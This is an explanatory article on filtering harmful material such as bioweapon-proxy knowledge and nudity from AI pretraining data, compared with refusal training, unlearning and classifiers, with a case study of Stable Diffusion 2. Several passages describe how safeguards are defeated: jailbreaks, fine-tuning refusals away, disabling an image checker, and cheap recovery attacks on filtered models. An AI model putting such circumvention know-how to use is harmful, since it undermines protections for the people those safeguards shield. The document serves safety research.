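# Filtering harmful content from pretraining data and preserving useful model capabilities

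## What filtering pretraining data means and what it is compared with

Data filtering is the removal of chosen material from a training dataset before an AI model learns from it. Developers filter to delete duplicate pages, for example, and some also filter for safety. They remove pornography so that an image generator will be bad at making it, or papers on dangerous viruses so that a chatbot will be little help to anyone planning a weapon. The usual alternative is to train on everything and add protection afterwards. The two approaches can differ in how long the protection lasts against someone trying to remove it, and in how much useful ability the model loses along with the harmful kind.

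### How a model learns from its data

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining a leading model uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The network learns chemistry without anyone programming it in, because chemistry helps it predict text about chemistry. Removing such text might therefore keep the model from learning the chemistry.

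Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but awkward to use for much else. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, turns it into a chatbot or a specialized model. Fine-tuning takes very little compute compared with pretraining. Developers use it to add safeguards, which attackers can remove by the same method.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to reverse a process that turns pictures into noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this process repeatedly adds a little random noise to a clean picture until only noise remains. In the common version that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes, the network receives a noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise that was added. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise and removes a little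 at each step, while a caption steers the result toward its description. A network trained on few nude images has had little practice at removing noise from them.

### Where a developer can step in

A developer can intervene in the data, the trained weights, or the inputs and outputs of the finished system. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) groups interventions in a similar way, by whether they prevent a capability from developing, remove it after pretraining, or constrain access to it. Safeguards that a developer adds after pretraining are called post-hoc safeguards.

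The most familiar of these is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples and human ratings until it declines certain requests. The main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate well. The model retains the knowledge, and users who find the right wording (a "jailbreak") can often still extract it.

Unlearning targets a model's knowledge of a chosen subject by changing the weights until the model does badly on it. The usual baseline is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Rathi and Radford (2026) use for comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Each layer of a network turns text into lists of numbers called activations. RMU pushes the activations for unwanted text toward a random direction and keeps those for other text steady.

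Circuit breaking also works on activations. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes training small add-on sets of weights to leave activations on harmless text unchanged and to turn activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. This is meant to disrupt the network's processing of harmful text.

Input and output classifiers are separate programs that read the request or the answer and block what they score as harmful, without changing the model itself. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, came with such a checker for explicit pictures. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloaded the model could switch the checker off.

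Later interventions are more convenient. Training-time methods need heavy computing, large datasets and access to the training pipeline, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, whereas a developer can add a classifier to a finished product. A developer who discovers after pretraining that the filter missed something has to either pretrain again or apply a post-hoc patch.

### Capability and propensity

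A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, and a propensity is what it tends to do when asked in the ordinary way. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction in their glossary, which defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently, and alignment as a propensity to use those capabilities as people intend. A model that could explain how to grow a pathogen but declines has the capability without the propensity, whereas a model that never learned the subject may comply, but its answer will be confident and wrong.

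Refusal training reduces a model's propensity to produce harmful output, while data filtering limits its capability to do so, at least when the target is a body of knowledge. Classifiers change neither, since they stand between the model and the user. Unlearning and circuit breaking are harder to place because they are meant to remove capability but may not do so. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who describe fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that survive underneath and revive quickly. If that is right, an unlearned model resembles one trained to refuse very persistently, because it fails tests of a capability it still has.

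O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not for propensities such as toxic language, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. They offer this as speculation to reconcile their own results with less encouraging ones on toxic text.

### Why open weights change the comparison

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, attackers can reach the model only through prompts and must get past any classifiers the company runs. The company can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Releasing the weights removes these safeguards, because anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. Bengio and colleagues add that release is irreversible, because copies persist even if a hosting site takes the model down, and nobody can force an update on them.

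A user of an open-weight model can delete an external filter by editing a line of code, and can fine-tune a refusal away. Any remaining protection must be in the weights themselves. Tamper resistance is the amount of retraining needed to undo that protection, and post-hoc techniques have had little of it. O'Brien and colleagues report, from earlier studies, that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights), and often fewer.

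They hypothesize that a capability the model never learned is harder to restore than one a developer has suppressed, because an attacker has to find material and teach the model the subject rather than only disrupt the suppression. Filtering can make restoration harder but not impossible. A model that never learned a fact can also still use it when a search tool or a user puts it in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

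One objection to the hypothesis is that filtering may also remove useful capabilities. Much of the material is dual-use, so a filter that removes what helps a weapon-maker may also remove what helps a vaccine researcher. A subtler objection is that a model may need to know a dangerous subject to recognise it and respond properly, so ignorance would make the model harder to guide. Rathi and Radford take this objection seriously but reply that, for a subject such as medicine, refusal only requires the model to distinguish the kind of text it has trained on from the kind it has not. That is easier than deciding whether familiar words are being used cruelly. The reply is plausible for a whole subject, but it doesn't apply to tone or manners.

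### How researchers measure loss and recovery

Experimenters divide what a model might learn into a forget domain, which it should not learn, and a retain domain, which it should. The forget domain is usually a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford use medicine because their models are too small to show dangerous abilities, and biology is the most closely related subject they want the models to still learn.

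The basic measure is loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a passage of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it).

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69; at one tenth, the loss would be about 2.30. A successful filter raises the forget loss and leaves the retain loss unchanged. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, prefer loss to exam scores because small models score near chance on multiple-choice questions, so exam scores may not reflect a real change in knowledge. However, nobody knows how much harm a given rise in loss prevents.

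With larger models, researchers do use exams, and then guessing becomes a nuisance. On a test with four options a model that knows nothing scores 25%. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, therefore report accuracy above chance:

score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance).

If filtering lowers a model's result from 45% to 35%, the score is 10/20, or 0.5. This means filtering has removed half of the measurable knowledge, although the raw figure fell by only 10 percentage points.

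Rathi and Radford also convert loss into equivalent training compute by calculating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's medical loss. For example, if the filtered model used 1,000 units of compute and an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss with 10, the filter has slowed medical learning a hundredfold.

Studies assess the durability of filtering by measuring recovery, which they define differently. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune a filtered model on articles from the medical database PubMed and count the tokens it needs to match the PubMed loss of an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues also require the filtered model to match the unfiltered one, on whichever metric they are testing, and convert the compute needed into dollars. O'Brien and colleagues run an attack of fixed length, 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens,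 and track exam scores throughout.

Calling filtering "durable" means little without saying how durability was measured. By their own measure, Glarou and Jaggi find that a filtered model of about one billion parameters catches up after roughly 100,000 tokens of further training, about five millionths of what it processed in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report substantial resistance across 300 million tokens. These figures need not conflict, because the studies differ in model size and subject, and picking up the vocabulary and style of medical articles is probably far easier than learning enough facts to pass an exam.

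Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. Obtaining that text may be most of the expense. The attack used material from WMDP, a multiple-choice test with an accompanying set of documents. The test covers harmless knowledge as a stand-in for weapons-relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

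### One filter on two axes

A filter usually gives each document a harmfulness score and removes every document that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more documents. In an invented example, a developer trains four models that differ only in the threshold and scores each by its accuracy above chance, scaled so that the unfiltered model scores 1.00.

| Documents removed | Weapons-related test (forget) | Ordinary biology test (retain) |
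|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Chen and colleagues plot results of this kind with usefulness on the horizontal axis and remaining harmful ability on the vertical axis, so the best results are in the bottom right corner. In the invented case, going from 1% to 5% lowers the biology score by 0.03 and the harmful score by 0.30, which looks like a good trade. Going from 5% to 20% lowers the biology score by another 0.17 and the harmful score by only 0.15. A better filter would move the whole curve toward the corner. Choosing a point on a given curve requires a judgement about how much biology is worth, which experiments can't settle.

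The chart does not show durability. An unlearned model might sit at the same point as a filtered one but lose its protection after an hour of fine-tuning.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Kamachee and colleagues count search results on model-sharing sites to see which image and video generators people use for explicit content. Usage records like these show how much trouble real users will go to before they choose another tool, which no laboratory test measures. They are weak evidence about causes, because successive models differ in more than their training data. The researchers name changes in architecture and the preferences of the user community as other possible explanations.

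In a paired training run, a team trains two models in the same way, one on the full data and one on the filtered data, and attributes the difference between them to the filter. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Otherwise, the filtered model might have done worse simply because it had less training data. Pretraining is so expensive that teams use small models and few repetitions, and Maiwald and colleagues could afford only one run for each model. The tests are also proxies, so a paired run shows a loss of measured knowledge, which is not the same as a reduction in harm.

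Comparing a pair of models straight after training also doesn't show how well the filtering withstands tampering, a question Chen and colleagues left to future work. Recovery tests address it by having researchers try to restore the missing ability, as an attacker would. If they restore it with little effort, the safeguard has failed for that model, but if they can't restore it, they have learned only that the attacks they tried did not work, and somebody else may know a better one.

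## How filters choose what to remove and what they remove by mistake

A developer can test a filter before training any model, by running it on labelled documents and counting its mistakes. If the filter leaves a harmful document in the data, the model may learn from it. If it removes a harmless one, the model may lose something useful. Two measures describe these errors:

precision = harmful documents removed / all documents removed

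recall = harmful documents removed / all harmful documents

A filter can easily do well on precision or recall alone. One that deletes the whole dataset has perfect recall, and one that deletes only a single bomb-making manual has perfect precision. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are high.

### A keyword list and a classifier

Pretraining datasets are so large that running a capable language model over every document would take too much compute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a fast test to clear most documents and a slower one to check the rest. They wanted to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, the harmless stand-in knowledge that WMDP covers.

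The first test is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build it, the team used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific keywords from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, and then to confirm that each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list includes "filoviruses", the family to which Ebola belongs, but also "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme in everyday laboratory use. A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the dataset without further checks, and about 91.6% of pretraining documents passed this way.

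Documents with two or more blocklist terms can go on to ModernBERT, a small language model that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to score text for the unwanted knowledge. The filter splits long documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Most of the labelled examples were scientific papers, which don't represent the rest of the web well. To add variety, the team had a smaller Llama model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and that Llama 3.3 then labelled.

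The "strong" version of the filter removes every document with two listed terms, without using ModernBERT. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in annealing, a shorter final stage with more scientific and instructional text. The "weak" version treats the main stage the same way but uses ModernBERT in annealing, where it removed only 4.96%. Both versions therefore used the keyword list alone to choose what to leave out of the first 500 billion tokens.

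Applying both filtering stages throughout took 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and about half of that went to generating the rewritten examples. The filtering run itself took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. A developer with enough compute to pretrain a model can also filter its data, so the filter's mistakes are a more serious drawback than the compute it uses.

### How much harmless text goes with the harmful

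*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites this "classifier" as an example of imprecise filtering, with 44% precision at 98% recall. In the original appendix, those figures (44.02% and 98.21%) are for the blocklist alone, without ModernBERT.

The test set has 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 contain the proxy knowledge and 19,521 do not. The blocklist caught 98.21% of the harmful documents, or about 10,616, and missed fewer than 200. If those it caught made up 44.02% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 24,115 documents, including some 13,500 harmless ones. It therefore removed about 127 harmless documents for every 100 harmful ones.

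The test set differs a lot from the web, however. Over a third of its documents are harmful, and many of the harmless ones are biology papers, which are hard to tell apart from the content the filter is meant to remove. It also contains 7,664 of the web pages that Llama labelled. The team collected those pages because the blocklist had flagged them, so every harmless one counts as a mistake. On the rest of the test set, precision is 58.28%.

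For ordinary web text, the pages that Llama labelled are probably a better guide. Llama labelled about 8,500 of the 75,000 pages (11%) as containing the proxy knowledge. If those labels are correct and the pages are typical of what the blocklist flags, the blocklist removes nearly eight harmless web pages for each harmful one. The main stage of pretraining drew on about 410 million documents, so the filter removed about 34.5 million. On this estimate, about 4 million of those were harmful and 30 million were not.

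ModernBERT's output supports the same conclusion, though only weakly, because ModernBERT learned partly from Llama's labels. With ModernBERT's threshold at 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist alone removed. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure either stage's accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it was too difficult, but they accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

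The weak filter made some odd mistakes in the annealing data, even after ModernBERT's check. The team printed a few randomly chosen documents that were removed, including a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET code from reverse engineering. Most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless.

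The 30 million harmless documents lost were only about 7% of the dataset, and the team made up the quantity by training on the remaining text for slightly more than one pass. The model still loses variety, mostly in biomedicine and public health. General test scores may barely change, as the later results for these models suggest, but a user who works in virology might notice the loss quickly.

### Six classifiers and a misleading test

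Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons so that it could be removed. The method that needs the least compute measures how densely a document mentions names from a list of dangerous entities. FastText, an older and very fast technique, learns which single words and word pairs are typical of harmful documents. Two other methods use a "canary" model that specializes in weapons text. If the canary predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document is probably weapons text too. The team made one canary by fine-tuning and the other by putting harmful documents in a model's prompt.

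The last two methods apply written rules about what counts as harmful. In one, the team fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples. In the other, they gave the rules to a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked it to flag violations.

The team had no labelled test documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and a version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On these documents, the prompted Claude had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

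Claude was too expensive to run over the whole pretraining dataset, so the small model scanned it and the team tried adding Claude as a second step. Although Claude had ranked first in the test, the two together filtered worse than the small model alone. Models trained on the data they filtered even did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on the unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real web documents differ from synthetic ones, so a high score on one kind may not carry over to the other. The line between harmful and harmless text may also be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. Another possible reason is that Claude was judging documents that Claude had written. A direct answer to an exam question about weapons is also probably easier to recognise than a harmful paragraph in a long web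 page. Finally, a second step that can only clear documents already flagged cannot raise recall, and lowers it whenever it clears a harmful document.

The team settled on the small model alone. Adding the list of dangerous names had made no consistent difference, perhaps because the model already caught most documents containing those names. So an F1 score on synthetic text is poor evidence that a filter will work. Training a model on the filtered data is a much better test, but it takes far more compute, so developers can try only a few filters that way.

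### Setting the threshold

Chen and colleagues settled on a threshold of 0.939 and O'Brien and colleagues on 0.0105. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because each classifier has its own scale, but a simple calculation shows what a threshold implies. Suppose the score p is the true probability that a document is harmful, that missing a harmful document costs H, and that losing a harmless one costs L. Removing the document is worthwhile if

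p × H > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + H).

If classifier scores were accurate probabilities, a threshold of 0.0105 would treat one missed harmful document as equal to about 94 lost harmless ones, and a threshold of 0.939 would treat one lost harmless document as equal to about 15 missed harmful ones. Classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability, and neither team reasoned in this way, but any choice of threshold implies some such trade. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of annealing documents. When they raised it to 0.5, the share removed fell from 4.96% to 2.02%. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 because it lowered the weapons score without a significant drop elsewhere.

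Strict thresholds can remove a lot of useful text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4, a large English web dataset, with Perspective API, which estimates how likely readers are to find a text toxic. They trained a model on the text that remained at each of three thresholds.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 remaining |
|---|---|
| Score above 0.2 | 85% |
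| Score above 0.1 | 57% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% |

Only about 0.6% of C4 documents get a Perspective score of 0.5 or higher, so almost everything the strictest setting removed was text that Perspective rated as probably harmless. The model trained on the remaining fifth predicted web text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

Developers may accept losses of this kind because a few missed documents can undo much of a filter's effect. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. The models' loss on Spanish, which should have stayed high, dropped quickly once the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories. This experiment may overstate the danger for weapons knowledge, since every Spanish sentence teaches some Spanish, while a particular laboratory method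 may appear in only a handful of papers. The result is still a reason to favor recall over precision.

### Whose text disappears

Filters wrongly remove some kinds of text more than others, and C4 was an early, well-documented case. Its makers removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the dataset without this step to see what it had removed. The filter had removed about 8% of pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

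Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on tweets. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The figures are rough because a model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, but the gap is very wide. Only 0.07% of the pages left in C4 were in African American English. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Of 50 removed pages mentioning "gay" that the team read, 36% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 22% of those mentioning "lesbian".

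Replacing the word list with a trained classifier may not solve the problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain that in the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, the "toxic" label often goes together with African American English or mentions of minorities. A classifier can learn to treat either as a sign of toxicity, and the filter then passes this error on to the language model. Welbl and colleagues found that their filtering raised loss on every group of texts they tested, and raised it most on texts by or about marginalized groups. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but after filtering, loss was higher on the sentences about women. OpenAI had a related problem when it filtered the training images for its image generator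 DALL-E 2.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on the same five samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each sample had about 100,000 English documents. They identified the people named in these documents who had entries in Wikidata, an online database, and counted how many mentions of each group each filter would remove. In their table, "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonized countries and some ethnic minorities in Western countries.

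| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
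| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters aimed at harm systematically remove more mentions of women. Their results for the C4 word list, FastText and profanity-check support this, with removal rates for women up to four times those for men. But the difference was negligible with Perspective, and the Hatebase list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Origin had a less consistent effect than gender, since the C4 list removed a smaller share of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same sex.

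Part of the gap comes from pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, though it was not among the five most common in the full samples. Stranisci and Hardmeier grant that removing such text is not necessarily bad. Their method covers only people well known enough to have a database entry, so it misses text about groups in general, which is where C4 lost so much text containing the word "gay".

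The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so a developer who picks one of them also picks a definition of harm, perhaps without noticing. The two similarity filters, which developers use to raise quality, are poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia version discarded 15% of all sentences but kept over 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged, and the Reddit version discarded 45% but kept 69% of the flagged ones. Both therefore increased the proportion of flagged sentences in the text.

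These studies concern offensive language. A weapons filter is unlikely to remove the same pages, but it makes mistakes in a similar way. Both kinds of filter treat words that are common in harmful text as signs of harm, so they also remove text that uses those words for other reasons. With the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance*, this affects text by public health officials, doctors and anyone who wrote about the pandemic.

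### Harm that depends on context

A better classifier might consider how a text treats its subject. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, and a toxic page promotes or assists the harm. For example, an IBM explainer on ethical hacking is topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. The scheme covers hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm.

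The distinction between topical and toxic pages matters because topical pages are common. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify a million pages from each of three datasets. It labelled 6.8% of pages in C4 as topical and 2.1% as toxic. In FineWeb, a newer web dataset, it labelled 10.6% as topical and 3.9% as toxic. A filter that removed pages based on subject alone would lose about three topical pages for every toxic one.

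Two experts read 491 pages to check the labels. GPT-4o's precision for toxic pages was 0.87 and its recall 0.79, compared with 0.80 and 0.51 for Perspective. GPT-4o still missed about a fifth of the toxic pages. Its recall was lowest for ideological harm (0.57) and for hate and violence (0.61), where one difficulty was pages that report a hateful statement or an attack without endorsing it. With the same prompt, recall was only 0.55 for Gemini 2 Flash and 0.23 for Gemma 2.

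GPT-4o is too expensive to run on trillions of tokens, so HarmFormer, a smaller classifier, was trained on its labels. HarmFormer reached 0.88 precision and 0.81 recall, but GPT-4o had also labelled the test pages, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, including its mistakes. On a separate public test set from OpenAI, HarmFormer's precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.84.

Even people sometimes disagree on these labels. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each sample of model output for toxicity, and their agreement was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Dodge and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, and that hateful text may contain no offensive words. Filters usually process only the text, without information about who wrote it or for whom.

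Dual-use science is harder to filter because the harm depends on what the reader does with it. One WMDP question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist needs to know that, and someone trying to modify a virus might too. Both would find the answer in the same paper, so no label on that paper can be right for both of them. Labelling single tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford do, spares more of the surrounding text but does not solve this problem.

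Measuring precision and recall requires a correct label for every document, and for dual-use text someone has to decide what counts as correct. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not address this problem and took WMDP as their target. A filter could match that target perfectly and still keep papers that would help an attacker in a way the test's writers had not thought of.

Safeguards that act when someone uses the model have an advantage here because they can consider the request and sometimes who is making it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could combine the two approaches by filtering dual-use papers out of the pretraining data, storing them in a separate database, and giving the model access to that database only for trusted users. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model.

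## What happened when Stable Diffusion was trained without nudity

Stability AI gave up that kind of control when it published the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022. In November it released version 2.0, after trying to remove adult content from the training data. Kamachee and colleagues call the change a "notable empirical success story of data filtering", because people have made very little explicit material with version 2. It is unclear how much filtering contributed to this, because Stability AI changed several other things at the same time, and hardly anybody adopted version 2 for harmless purposes either.

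### The first version and its removable checker

The first versions of Stable Diffusion (1.x) were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. The dataset contained a lot of pornography, and in 2023 investigators also found child sexual abuse material in it. Google had trained its image generator Imagen on a LAION dataset, but according to Fortune (2023), it decided in 2022 not to release the model publicly after an audit found pornography and racist slurs.

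Stability AI's protections were a licence, a user agreement, a beta test and the explicit-image checker, which users could switch off. Nobody can enforce a licence on a model running on a stranger's computer. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the beta test had covered sexual images of real people.

Early misuse mostly involved celebrities, presumably because the training data contained so many pictures of them. That changed with DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from September 2022 that can teach a model to draw a particular person from three to five photographs. Volunteers built simple interfaces and shared copies of the model that they had fine-tuned on pornography. People with no technical skill could then make sexual images of someone they knew. By the time Stability AI released a filtered model, an unfiltered one was already circulating, with good tools built around it.

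### A strict filter and an angry reception

For version 2.0, Stability AI used a LAION classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. According to the *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the company removed images using a threshold of 0.1, which it called conservative, and kept only those with a predicted aesthetic score of at least 4.5. It then trained the model from scratch, for 550,000 steps on small images and 850,000 on larger ones. Fine-tuning a 1.x model instead might have preserved what that model had learned about nudity.

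A threshold of 0.1 is low. By the same rough calculation as for the text filters, it implies that missing one explicit picture is as bad as losing nine harmless ones.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. An image generator can combine subjects it learned from separate pictures, so a model that has learned to draw both children and naked adults might combine the two. Removing either subject from the training data should make this harder, and the company removed the nudity. OpenAI had also filtered the training data for DALL-E 2 earlier that year, but it kept that model's weights private.

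Many users objected. Creative Bloq quoted one who said the filter "got triggered by every other classical painting" and another who argued that a model cannot create what it has never seen. Members of Unstable Diffusion, a community project for explicit images, planned a fundraising campaign to train models without restrictions.

Mostaque replied that anyone who wanted nudity could fine-tune it back in. He also said that removing content from a trained model is difficult and that adding it is much easier. This is a good argument for filtering before training, but it also means that the filter would not stop a user who was willing to fine-tune the model.

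### Why people came out badly

Users also complained that version 2.0 was worse at drawing people, even clothed ones. Stability AI largely agreed in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The company wrote that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. It also said that images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved.

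The company loosened the filter and continued training from version 2.0. According to the model description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, the higher-resolution model trained for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. The looser filter therefore applied to only about 8% of the model's training steps overall. At 0.98, the filter removes only pictures that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe. This reverses the implied trade-off, so that losing one harmless picture now counts as much as missing 49 explicit ones.

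Stability AI reported that version 2.1 had better anatomy and hands than 2.0. This is the best evidence that the filter made the model worse at drawing people, because the text encoder and basic design stayed the same between the two versions. But the company listed "more data, training, and less restrictive dataset filtering" as the differences, and the extra training alone might have helped. Comparing the model after the 55,000 steps with strict filtering with the model after the 155,000 steps with looser filtering would have helped separate the effects of training and filtering, but the release notes contain no such comparison and no measurement of anatomy.

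Even if the filter was to blame, it could have done the damage in two ways. Stability AI blamed false positives, harmless pictures of people that the classifier mistook for adult content. Many users believed instead that a model needs to train on nudes to draw clothed people well, much as art students draw from life. A more precise classifier would fix false positives, but if the users were right, filtering out nudity would inevitably lead to bad anatomy. The improvement in version 2.1 is consistent with both explanations, since a threshold of 0.98 lets misjudged portraits back into the data and probably some actual nudity too.

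Whatever the cause, the damage was narrow. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compares several generators on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether a picture contains the objects, numbers, colors and positions in the prompt. Version 2.1 scored 0.50 overall, against 0.43 for version 1.5, and was ahead in every category, including two objects (0.51 against 0.38) and counting (0.44 against 0.35). Its new text encoder may well explain the improvement. GenEval has no category for anatomy, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no loss in version 2.

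### Celebrities and artists

Users of version 2.0 also found that it could no longer produce convincing pictures of celebrities or imitate particular artists. They often cited Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name people had added to a huge number of prompts. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed his work from the training data.

Mostaque denied this, saying "There has been no specific filtering of artists here" in a statement reproduced in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). He attributed the change to the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that steer the image. Version 1 used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on undisclosed data. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, a new encoder that LAION had developed, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Mostaque told users that OpenAI's data had contained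 "loads of celebrities and artists" and that LAION's did not.

This explanation is plausible. If an encoder was trained on few examples of the name "Greg Rutkowski" alongside his paintings, the name will hardly affect the picture, even if the image network was trained on hundreds of his works. There is also no obvious reason why a nudity filter would remove the work of an artist who paints dragons. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, also attributed the loss of nudity to the filtered data and the loss of artists to the encoder. However, Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that Stability AI wanted to avoid lawsuits, which is some reason to be cautious about the company's account. The filter may still have contributed to the loss of celebrities, since it removed so many pictures of people.

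The change of encoder also makes it harder to say why version 2 was bad at explicit pictures. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*, the company had removed most explicit content from the training data for both OpenCLIP and the image models. If so, explicit words in a prompt may have lost some of their effect, as Rutkowski's name did. The cause would still be data filtering, but of the encoder's data rather than the image models' data, which people usually discuss.

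### What nobody knows about SDXL

In July 2023 Stability AI released SDXL, which became very popular for generating explicit images. Its technical report has no details about explicit content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the company "appears to have reverted" to training on such content after the backlash, based mainly on the jump in explicit use.

Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, the main site for sharing modified versions of Stable Diffusion, told a journalist in December 2023 that SDXL had become worse at drawing human bodies because Stability AI had filtered out adult content (404 Media, *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*). He argued that a model with no training on genitals would also draw odd-looking fingers, because its weights affect one another.

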